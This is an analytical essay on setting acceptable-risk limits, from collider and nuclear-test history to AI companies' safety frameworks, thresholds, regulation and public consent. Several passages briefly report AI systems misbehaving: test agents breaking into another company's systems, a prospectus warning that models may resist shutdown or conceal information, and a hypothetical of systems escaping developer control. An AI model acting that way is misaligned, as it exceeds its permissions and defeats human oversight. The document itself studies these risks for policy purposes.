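Assessors without a stake are hard to find, because the people who understand strange matter or bird flu best usually work on them. Assessors with a stake can still get the calculation right. In 1979, two physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, confirmed that no nuclear weapon could ignite the air or the sea. To burn, the sea would need 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as it has, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. But the mistakes in the first Brookhaven review made the collider look safer than the evidence showed, and a critic who was not on the panel found them. A second team assigned to attack the safety case would have cost very little compared with the collider.

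If Brookhaven had published a risk limit beforehand, even one as lenient as one in a million, its reviewers could hardly have called one in 10,000 comfortable. Setting a limit before anyone has estimated the risk also makes it harder to choose one that lets the work go ahead. Compton's limit, if he set one, had this advantage, but no one outside the project could check whether he kept to it.

The outsiders who stopped research were mostly those who controlled its funding. Congress ended the Texas collider because of its cost, and the White House paused the virus experiments by withholding grants. Local governments have occasionally been able to stop research too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to examine them. The board questioned scientists for months, then recommended that the work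 continue with more safeguards, and the council agreed. This shows that lay people can judge a technical risk sensibly, though the residents of one city could not speak for everyone an escaped organism might reach.

Governments have also imposed risks on the whole world, usually without asking anyone. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), written at Los Alamos in March 1947, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air. Between 1945 and 1980, five countries carried out more than 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the fallout reached people everywhere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its tests in the Pacific. In June 1973 the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while it considered the case. France did not accept the court's jurisdiction and exploded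 more bombs that summer. In 1974 France said it would move its tests underground, and the court dropped the case without deciding whether the atmospheric tests had been lawful.

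## How do AI companies set the risk they will accept?

AI companies have promised to set limits in advance on the risk they will accept. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model at all if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

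The companies could choose to base a threshold on an estimate of the risk itself, on what a model can do, or on its safeguards and how people would use it. Most chose to base it on what a model can do, which is called a capability threshold. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that nine of 12 published policies had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development (cited in Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*).

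### Why companies test capabilities

A capability threshold is easier to apply than a risk threshold because the company only has to test what its model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer network. A risk threshold would require the company to estimate how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster, and there is no record from which to calculate this.

Koessler and colleagues compare risk and capabilities with a third measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company knows early on how much computation a model will use, but that amount is a very imperfect guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide, and the risk itself would be the best if anyone could estimate it reliably.

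A capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company accepts. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies first define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

An example with invented figures shows how this could work. A company decides that its model may add at most one chance in 1,000 a year that somebody starts a deadly epidemic. Its analysts think 100 people a year would try. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by no more than:

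1/1,000 ÷ 100 = 1/100,000

The company looks for a test result that would indicate the model gives this much help, such as novices completing a difficult laboratory step with its advice, and makes that result its capability threshold. If the company adds filters that stop 99 of the 100 people, the model could raise the remaining person's chance by up to one in 1,000 without exceeding the company's limit. A more capable model therefore needs better filters. But if 1,000 people would try instead of 100, the risk is ten times what the company meant to accept, and the company could not tell this from the test results.

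Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that writes down a risk threshold in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that a higher risk is acceptable, and can spend its safety budget more consistently across different dangers. The main objection is that risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low ones. NASA's managers, who had an interest in a low estimate, greatly underestimated the risk of losing a space shuttle. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until the estimates improve.

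### Three frameworks compared

Companies set out their thresholds in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks, which they revise often. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, lists eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. The table compares Anthropic's policy with the frameworks of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

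| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.3 (May 2026) | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) |
| Example of a threshold | AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | A model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | A model helps with major cyberattacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
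| Highest acceptable probability of harm | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Who decides | In the 2025 version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Internal safety councils |

OpenAI comes closest to stating a risk threshold. Its framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it sets no maximum acceptable probability for such harm, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would accept a one in 100 chance of it or only one in a million.

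OpenAI's framework has two levels for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI classified its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models at that level, and responded by preparing stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI can therefore go ahead with a model at the highest level if the safeguards are adequate, and the risk it accepts depends on how well they work.

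The same model can cross one company's threshold and not another's. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI looks at what a model can do, while Google DeepMind looks at how much harm it would add. A model that automates attacks might reach OpenAI's High level but stay below Google DeepMind's threshold if few attackers could access it. Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk in an earlier policy and planned to set a threshold later, but it dropped the category in version 3.0 of the policy, which has no cyber threshold.

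Capability thresholds have also become harder to test as models approach them. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In November it told the US securities regulator that it had met a newer version of this threshold, the one in the table. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. A document about its newest model, dated the day before it told the regulator, gave Anthropic's view, held with uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

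Those two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. METR had just reviewed the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Acting on a forecast is cautious because the company can prepare before a dangerous model exists, but outsiders cannot check the decision by running a test.

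Anthropic has promised regular reports that quantify the risk from its deployed models, but the main claims in its August *Risk Report* (2026) are in words rather than numbers. For example, the report calls the expected harm from known misalignment (a model's tendency to pursue goals its developers did not intend) "low", and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave no figure when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, but that the right choices can make them "very small".

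### What changed in 2026

The biggest change to Anthropic's policy was to what the company does when safeguards are not ready. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025, Anthropic could release a model that had passed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing the model. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Nathan Calvin's criticism that the new version gives up unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risk.

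In return, Anthropic now publishes the risk reports and a list of safety goals. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has also been able to request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, although no incident had forced it to. A company may therefore hold back without having pledged to, even to its own disadvantage. But without a pledge, outsiders could not have counted on the delay and would have had no basis for objecting if it had not happened.

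OpenAI made its changes after an accident in July, when AI agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked this incident with early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it also began to rewrite the framework, much of which dates from 2023. It promised closer monitoring and safeguards at an earlier stage of development. These measures fill a gap, because a threshold for releasing a model does not prevent harm during testing.

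No finished rewrite seems to have appeared by the end of November, and it is unclear how much OpenAI's internal checks have changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk assessment team in July, which the company disputes. OpenAI described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November, how its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee review decisions, and said that it had held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

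### How the frameworks score

Outsiders have tried to measure how much these documents commit a company to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%.

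Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many of the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders cannot easily examine that level and cannot tell when the company raises it.

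Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Kaplan and Garrick accounted for such dangers by adding an "other" category to their list of scenarios. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when describing important steps like a pause.

The scores have limits as evidence. Stelling and colleagues, from the organisation SaferAI, graded the companies against a scheme that some of the researchers had helped to design, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement. They assessed whether a document contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is adequate or the company keeps it, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's new policy. But the result on risk tolerance depends little on the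 grading scheme, since anyone can check that the three frameworks above contain no probability.

### Marginal risk

Several companies judge their models partly by marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as competitors' models already on the market. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

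The case for this approach is strongest when equally capable models are already available. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally good at finding security flaws and have equally weak safeguards. If one company withdrew its model, attackers could use the other four, so the number of attacks would hardly fall. But people who repair the flaws would lose a useful tool, and customers might move to less careful companies.

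The trouble is that the baseline moves. Imagine that the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1% a year before anyone releases a capable model, and that every company may release a model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk:

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
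| 10th | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 20th | 2.9% | 3.0% | 0.1 points | 2.0 points |

Each of the 20 releases passes, but together they triple the risk. Stefánsson's hypothetical government had the same problem when it made ten changes that each seemed too small to matter.

A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Google DeepMind measures the harm from its models against a world without generative AI. If the companies in the example used such a baseline and allowed one extra percentage point in total, the 11th release would exceed the limit. But the 11th company could fairly object that its model adds no more danger than each of the ten before it.

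The argument that equally capable models are already available also applies better to misuse than to accidents. An attacker who needs only one model gains little from a second, so two equally helpful models may be barely more dangerous than one. But each model that could escape its developer's control adds a separate risk. If two companies each run a system with an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and it falls to 1% if either company stops running its system.

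Even for misuse, the argument justifies each company's decision only while the others carry on. If all five companies withdrew their models or improved their safeguards together, attackers could not switch to a less protected model from another company. The companies recognise this. Anthropic has called safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its framework will protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, cited the competitive disadvantage of acting alone and proposed that developers adopt shared capability thresholds and demonstrate their safeguards before crossing one.

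### A common measure of harm

Shared thresholds would need a common unit. Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm, which they calculate separately for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

A model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack. Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into hospitals, that 2% succeed and that each success costs $5 million. With a new model they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed:

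without AI: 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million = $100 million

with AI: 1,500 × 0.04 × $5 million = $300 million

The model adds $200 million of harm a year if anyone can use it through the developer's servers. Anterola and colleagues multiply this figure by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. If only vetted customers had access, the factor might be 0.2 and the added harm $40 million. If anyone could download the model, the factor might be 1.5 and the added harm $300 million, because users could remove the safeguards. A capability test alone would give the same result in all three cases.

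For cyberattacks, there is enough evidence to attempt the calculation. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They measure AI capability using a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. They conclude that the companies could share a limit at the level of OpenAI's High threshold, because it describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's threshold. The companies cannot yet share a limit at OpenAI's Critical level, because the other two have no equivalent.

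The figures are less reliable than the method. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. If AI increased the harm from cybercrime by 1%, it would add $5 billion a year based on the global estimate, but $166 million based on the reported losses. A company could therefore be far above or far below a limit of $1 billion a year, depending on which baseline its analysts chose. Anterola and colleagues treat the reported losses as a lower bound and stress that their success rates and release factors are illustrative. They do not intend the calculation to decide whether a company may release a model.

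For biological weapons, they use the same formula but propose no limit, because there is too little evidence. Criminals attack computers every day, but biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can say with any confidence how many people would attempt one, how often they would succeed or how many people they would kill. A limit calculated from three guesses would look more precise than it is, so the formula is useful here mainly for showing which evidence is missing.

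Anterola and colleagues do not estimate harm for AI that automates AI research, since it could make many different dangers worse. They suggest measuring how fast AI has been improving and treating a new model that breaks the trend as crossing a threshold. They think this threshold would cover what all three companies already have in mind. It would give early warning, but a company could stay below it and still reach a dangerous level of capability more slowly.

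### What the law requires

The EU asks companies to decide for themselves what risk is acceptable and then keep to that decision. Its AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must define and justify their criteria for accepting each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The criteria are normally measurable levels of capability. A company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

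The code also requires a safety margin to allow for mistakes in the tests, failed safeguards and improvements in the model after testing. For example, a company that considers a model dangerous once it can complete 80% of the steps in a simulated attack might act at 60%, because users often find ways to get more out of a model than testers did. The code gives no figure for the margin, and choosing one is difficult. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer as it scaled up its models. A year later the company reported that it could not confidently predict such a buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead.

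California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This gives the company's promises some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Among other criticisms, Calvin says Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on how it uses its models internally. Amodei responded to these criticisms by citing costly choices Anthropic had made in favour of caution, including supporting SB 53 and delaying its Mythos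 model.

The definition's threshold of more than 50 victims determines which risks a company must cover in its framework. The ordinary law on negligence, defective products and crime still applies from the first victim. California also requires a developer to report an incident in which it loses control of a model and even one person is hurt.

The complaint is partly right, though. California's definition counts the victims of a single incident, so a model that contributed to ten disasters with 40 deaths each would not meet it, despite 400 deaths in all. The definition also covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of harm above its threshold, without setting a probability at which a company must stop. HSE's criterion for British industrial sites, by contrast, limits how often an accident with 50 or more deaths may happen.

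## Should a private company decide a risk borne by all of humanity?

Where no law sets a limit, each AI company decides how much danger is acceptable, including for people who have never used its products. Whether this is permissible depends partly on when anyone may endanger others without asking them.

### Imposing risk without consent

Suppose a man aims a six-chamber revolver loaded with one bullet at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, but the gun doesn't fire. Most people would say he wronged her, even though she wakes unharmed and never finds out. In the 1980s the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson examined whether people have a right not to be put at risk, separate from their right not to be harmed.

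If people have such a right, and only their consent can waive it, ordinary life becomes impossible. Drivers slightly endanger pedestrians, and people who light gas stoves slightly endanger their neighbours, but they can't ask everyone for permission first. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff called this the problem of paralysis in a 2012 survey of the literature. They also criticised the alternative of allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total costs. A factory could pass that test by making thousands of customers slightly richer while the same 50 neighbours bear all the danger.

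Robert Nozick admitted in 1974 that under a theory based on individual rights, like his own, it is hard to determine how small a risk must be before it stops violating anyone's rights. He considered letting people impose risks on others as long as they compensate anyone they harm. But some harms frighten people even if they are sure of being compensated, so he thought society could ban the acts that cause such fear. It would then owe compensation to people disadvantaged by the ban, such as an epileptic who may not drive.

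Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different solution in 2003, in which everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic is roughly such a system, since most people both cause the danger and benefit from the roads.

### Can anything replace consent to extinction?

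AI fits Hansson's description less well. A few companies create the danger, everyone bears it, and nothing obliges the companies to share the gains. Supporters of AI can answer that new medicines would eventually reach almost everybody, but people would still benefit unequally from faster progress. A patient with incurable cancer may have good reason to want it at a 1% risk of extinction, while a healthy child has much more to lose.

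A company cannot compensate anyone after an extinction, but it could pay people beforehand. At $1 million per life, a tenth of the usual American figure, compensation for a 1% chance of extinction would be $10,000 each, or $80 trillion for eight billion people. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price when it listed in November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If its owners divided all of that equally among everyone, each person would get $137.50, which at the same rate would compensate for a risk of about one in 7,300. Some people would refuse any sum, and paying them anyway would not mean they had consented.

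When people disagree and cannot all have their way, they usually vote. Voting works partly because the losing side can campaign to reverse the result, which is impossible after an extinction. Children and later generations cannot vote, and most of the world's adults have no vote in the countries where AI companies work. Requiring everyone to agree would give each person a veto, but people would also die if someone vetoed a technology that could have cured their diseases.

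No procedure can obtain real consent to a risk of extinction. Decision-makers can still give the people at risk representation, show them the evidence and preserve the power to stop. A company that decides internally does none of these things unless it chooses to.

### Private gains and shared losses

A company also has a financial reason to accept more risk than society would. Suppose a firm with €10 million in assets runs a plant that has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident causing €1 billion in damage. A safeguard that removes the danger costs €500,000:

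society's expected loss: 1/1,000 × €1 billion = €1,000,000

the firm's expected loss: 1/1,000 × €10 million = €10,000

A firm that considers only its own losses may not buy a safeguard, even one worth twice its price to society. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A court cannot collect more than the firm owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm too little reason to be careful. Limited liability adds to the problem, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

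The gap is far wider for extinction. At Anthropic's offer price, a 1% chance of extinction costs the company's owners an expected $11 billion in share value, compared with $80 trillion for humanity as a whole. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that the state grants limited liability on the assumption that somebody insures, regulates or compensates for the harm a company does. It concludes that only regulation in advance can work for existential harm.

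If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the managers of the company responsible would die too, which gives them a reason for caution that the distant owner of a chemical plant lacks. But this reason covers only their own lives and those of people they care about, and they may weigh it against great wealth or the hope of ending disease. Accepting the risk for themselves doesn't give them the authority to impose it on everyone else.

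Insurers can correct part of the problem by charging dangerous firms more. But Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that insurers are also drafting broad exclusions for AI.

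A company's own assessors have a stake in the answer, as did the physicists who reviewed the safety of particle colliders. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits it must decide for itself when a model has been tested enough, and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. Anthropic would also find a long pause hard to afford, because it has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of that within 12 months, roughly what it would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

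Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry, because its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. But this arrangement leaves the decision about how much risk to accept to a small group that the public did not choose.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every company were careful and impartial, it would still be dangerous to let each one decide alone. Suppose that a project is too risky and that five companies assess it separately. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly finding the risk acceptable, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one proceeds is:

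1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 20 companies it would be 88%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The most optimistic company determines the outcome, and it is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

Real companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be only 10%. Their shared mistakes would then be the main danger, and another company's opinion would not help.

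Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people who could each act alone, with consequences for everyone, defer to the group to some extent, for instance by following the majority. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, and any of them could go ahead alone, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%. Requiring three of the five to approve would reduce that chance to 0.9%, and requiring all five would reduce it to one in 100,000. But if the project were safe and each company had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, requiring unanimity would block it 41% of the time.

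The best rule therefore depends on which mistake is worse. For most products, wrongly refusing can do as much harm as wrongly proceeding. For a risk of extinction, wrongly proceeding is normally worse, because the companies can reconsider a refusal a year later.

### The case for letting companies decide

Those who would let companies decide point first to the companies' expertise. The people who train a model usually know its weaknesses best, and governments struggle to hire people with the same skills. This is a good reason to use a company's knowledge when estimating a risk, but not to let the company decide how much risk is too much, because that depends on what the people in danger stand to gain and lose. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that makers of food and medicine also know their products well, but governments do not let them be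 the sole judges of safety.

Companies can also act quickly. An engineer can shut down a model in minutes, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. But a legislature can authorise a regulator to act at once, as aviation regulators can when they ground an aircraft. Requiring approval before release is slower, but a deadline for the regulator can limit the delay.

Any delay also delays benefits such as cures, but a company does not count those benefits fully either. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their inventions created, so profit-seeking firms may be too cautious about ordinary inventions. The comparison reverses for extinction, because a firm's owners would bear an even smaller share of the losses. At $1 million per life, Anthropic's owners could lose no more than about one 7,300th of the total loss. A firm that kept 2% of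 the benefits would therefore count a share of them roughly 150 times as large as the share it counted of the losses.

Companies most often argue that rivals would proceed anyway. Anthropic has argued that if one company paused alone, its competitors could move ahead, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic warns investors AI could threaten humanity in its IPO prospectus* (2026). NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that going too slowly would put "the wrong people" in charge of AI.

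This argument has force if the leading company is more careful than its rivals and uses its lead to make the technology safer. However, every company can claim to be the careful one, and each new competitor makes the race faster. Even if the argument is right, it supports building AI under present conditions, but not letting a company keep the final say once a government can restrain all of them. The Common Dreams article argues that law, monitoring and enforcement exist to solve collective problems like this one.

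The remaining argument is that governments may be worse at making this decision. An industry can capture its regulator, and a government may itself want to use the technology dangerously. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September.

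That dispute is a good reason not to let officials order a company to build or release something, but it does not show that a company should be able to proceed over an official's objection. If a project needed approval from both the company and a regulator, the company could still refuse, but it could no longer accept the risk alone. If each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, both would approve it only 1% of the time.

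### What happened with the Boeing 737 MAX

Requiring two approvals helps only if the second is independent. American aviation shows what can happen when it isn't. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the company's own aircraft. This saved money and made use of people who understood the designs. For years it seemed to work well. Between 2010 and 2018, accidents on large American airlines killed only one passenger.

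Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. Its engineers rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic because they assumed pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The software therefore did not have to meet the strictest requirements, including the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. Faulty readings brought down a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

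Congressional investigators later found that 39% of respondents to Boeing's 2016 survey of its authorised employees said they perceived undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software.

The regulator also failed when it had the information. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later, after most other countries had acted.

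The Boeing case is evidence against leaving safety to the manufacturer and against relying on one national regulator. It doesn't show that all delegation is unsafe, since delegation had a good record before then. But aviation authorities could correct their mistake after two crashes because the victims were a tiny part of humanity and investigators could recover the wreckage.

### The dispute of 2026

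On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Amodei replied on CNN that Coxon had criticised the pace of the whole industry and had called Anthropic its most responsible member. The two statements are compatible, because the most responsible company in a race can still take too much risk.

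Three days after the resignation, Amodei called on companies to slow the improvement of their models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. In an interview published the same day, Altman said that a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that companies should not take a risk of 8% or 6% either (TimesLIVE, 2026). He doubted that anyone could estimate such a number, and he did not say what risk he would accept. A 6% chance of killing everyone means 480 million expected deaths. Almost all the risks that regulators argue about are smaller than 6%, so rejecting that figure does not settle whether they are acceptable.

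Hindustan Times reports that Trump dismissed the concerns and said that outpacing China mattered most. His former adviser David Sacks suggested that companies that wanted to slow down should do it themselves. The article also says that Amodei's proposals would do Anthropic's business little harm, and might help it if they also slowed the makers of cheaper open models. That commercial motive is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

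Later that month Reuters obtained Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who may buy its shares. In it, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said its models might resist shutdown or conceal information, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). The company told investors that its revenue depended on a steady series of new models. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work.

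Anthropic published the prospectus on 26 October, and 93 of its 335 pages covered risks. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. In November investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares.

The securities lawyer John Coffee told Hindustan Times that these warnings limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Investors who read them and buy anyway have accepted only a financial risk, not a risk of death on behalf of everybody else. The Common Dreams article objects that nobody has asked the public.

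Amodei published a more detailed plan on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes his outline for a law that would let the government block unsafe models and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Under current American law, only Anthropic would make that judgment.

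### Whom the public would trust

Surveys have found little support for letting companies decide alone. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) asked 400 American voters and about 120 AI experts who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international bodies, treaties and non-governmental organisations, while about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. The experts were a small fraction of the 8,000 the researchers contacted, and both groups answered before the incidents of 2026.

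Public distrust over AI extends to governments as well as companies. In a survey that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In Britain, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88% of people thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

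None of these surveys included a question about what probability of extinction would be tolerable. Their evidence that people want an outside check is stronger than their evidence about which institution should provide it.

### Who could overrule a company?

The proposals for such a check differ most in whether anyone outside the company can stop its work:

| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Who can stop the work |
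|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Internal teams, outside auditors and a board committee | The companies |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies, unless a law does | Outsiders with the access of an employee | The companies |
| Illinois audits | The companies | Outside auditors | The companies |
| EU enforcement | The companies, under the EU's code | The European Commission | The Commission, for models on the EU market |
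| Licensing | A regulator | The regulator and independent testers | The regulator |
| Liability with insurance | Courts and insurers, indirectly | Insurers before the harm, courts after it | Usually nobody, though an insurer can refuse cover |
| Public ownership | The government | Government auditors | A board with legal authority |
| Citizens' panel | The panel, as a recommendation | Experts whom the panel questions | Whoever appointed the panel |
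| Treaty | The member states | Inspectors | Each state on its own territory |

The White House accord of September is voluntary. At a meeting on 3 December, its six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, much as Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft.

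Evaluators who work permanently inside a company could see dangerous models before release and investigate accidents, both of which a yearly audit may miss. Amodei and Altman have both promised to let such evaluators in. Like the auditors in Illinois, these evaluators can tell others what they find, but someone else must have the power to act on it.

The EU goes further, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. But these powers are weakest when the danger comes from a developer training a model or using it internally in another country.

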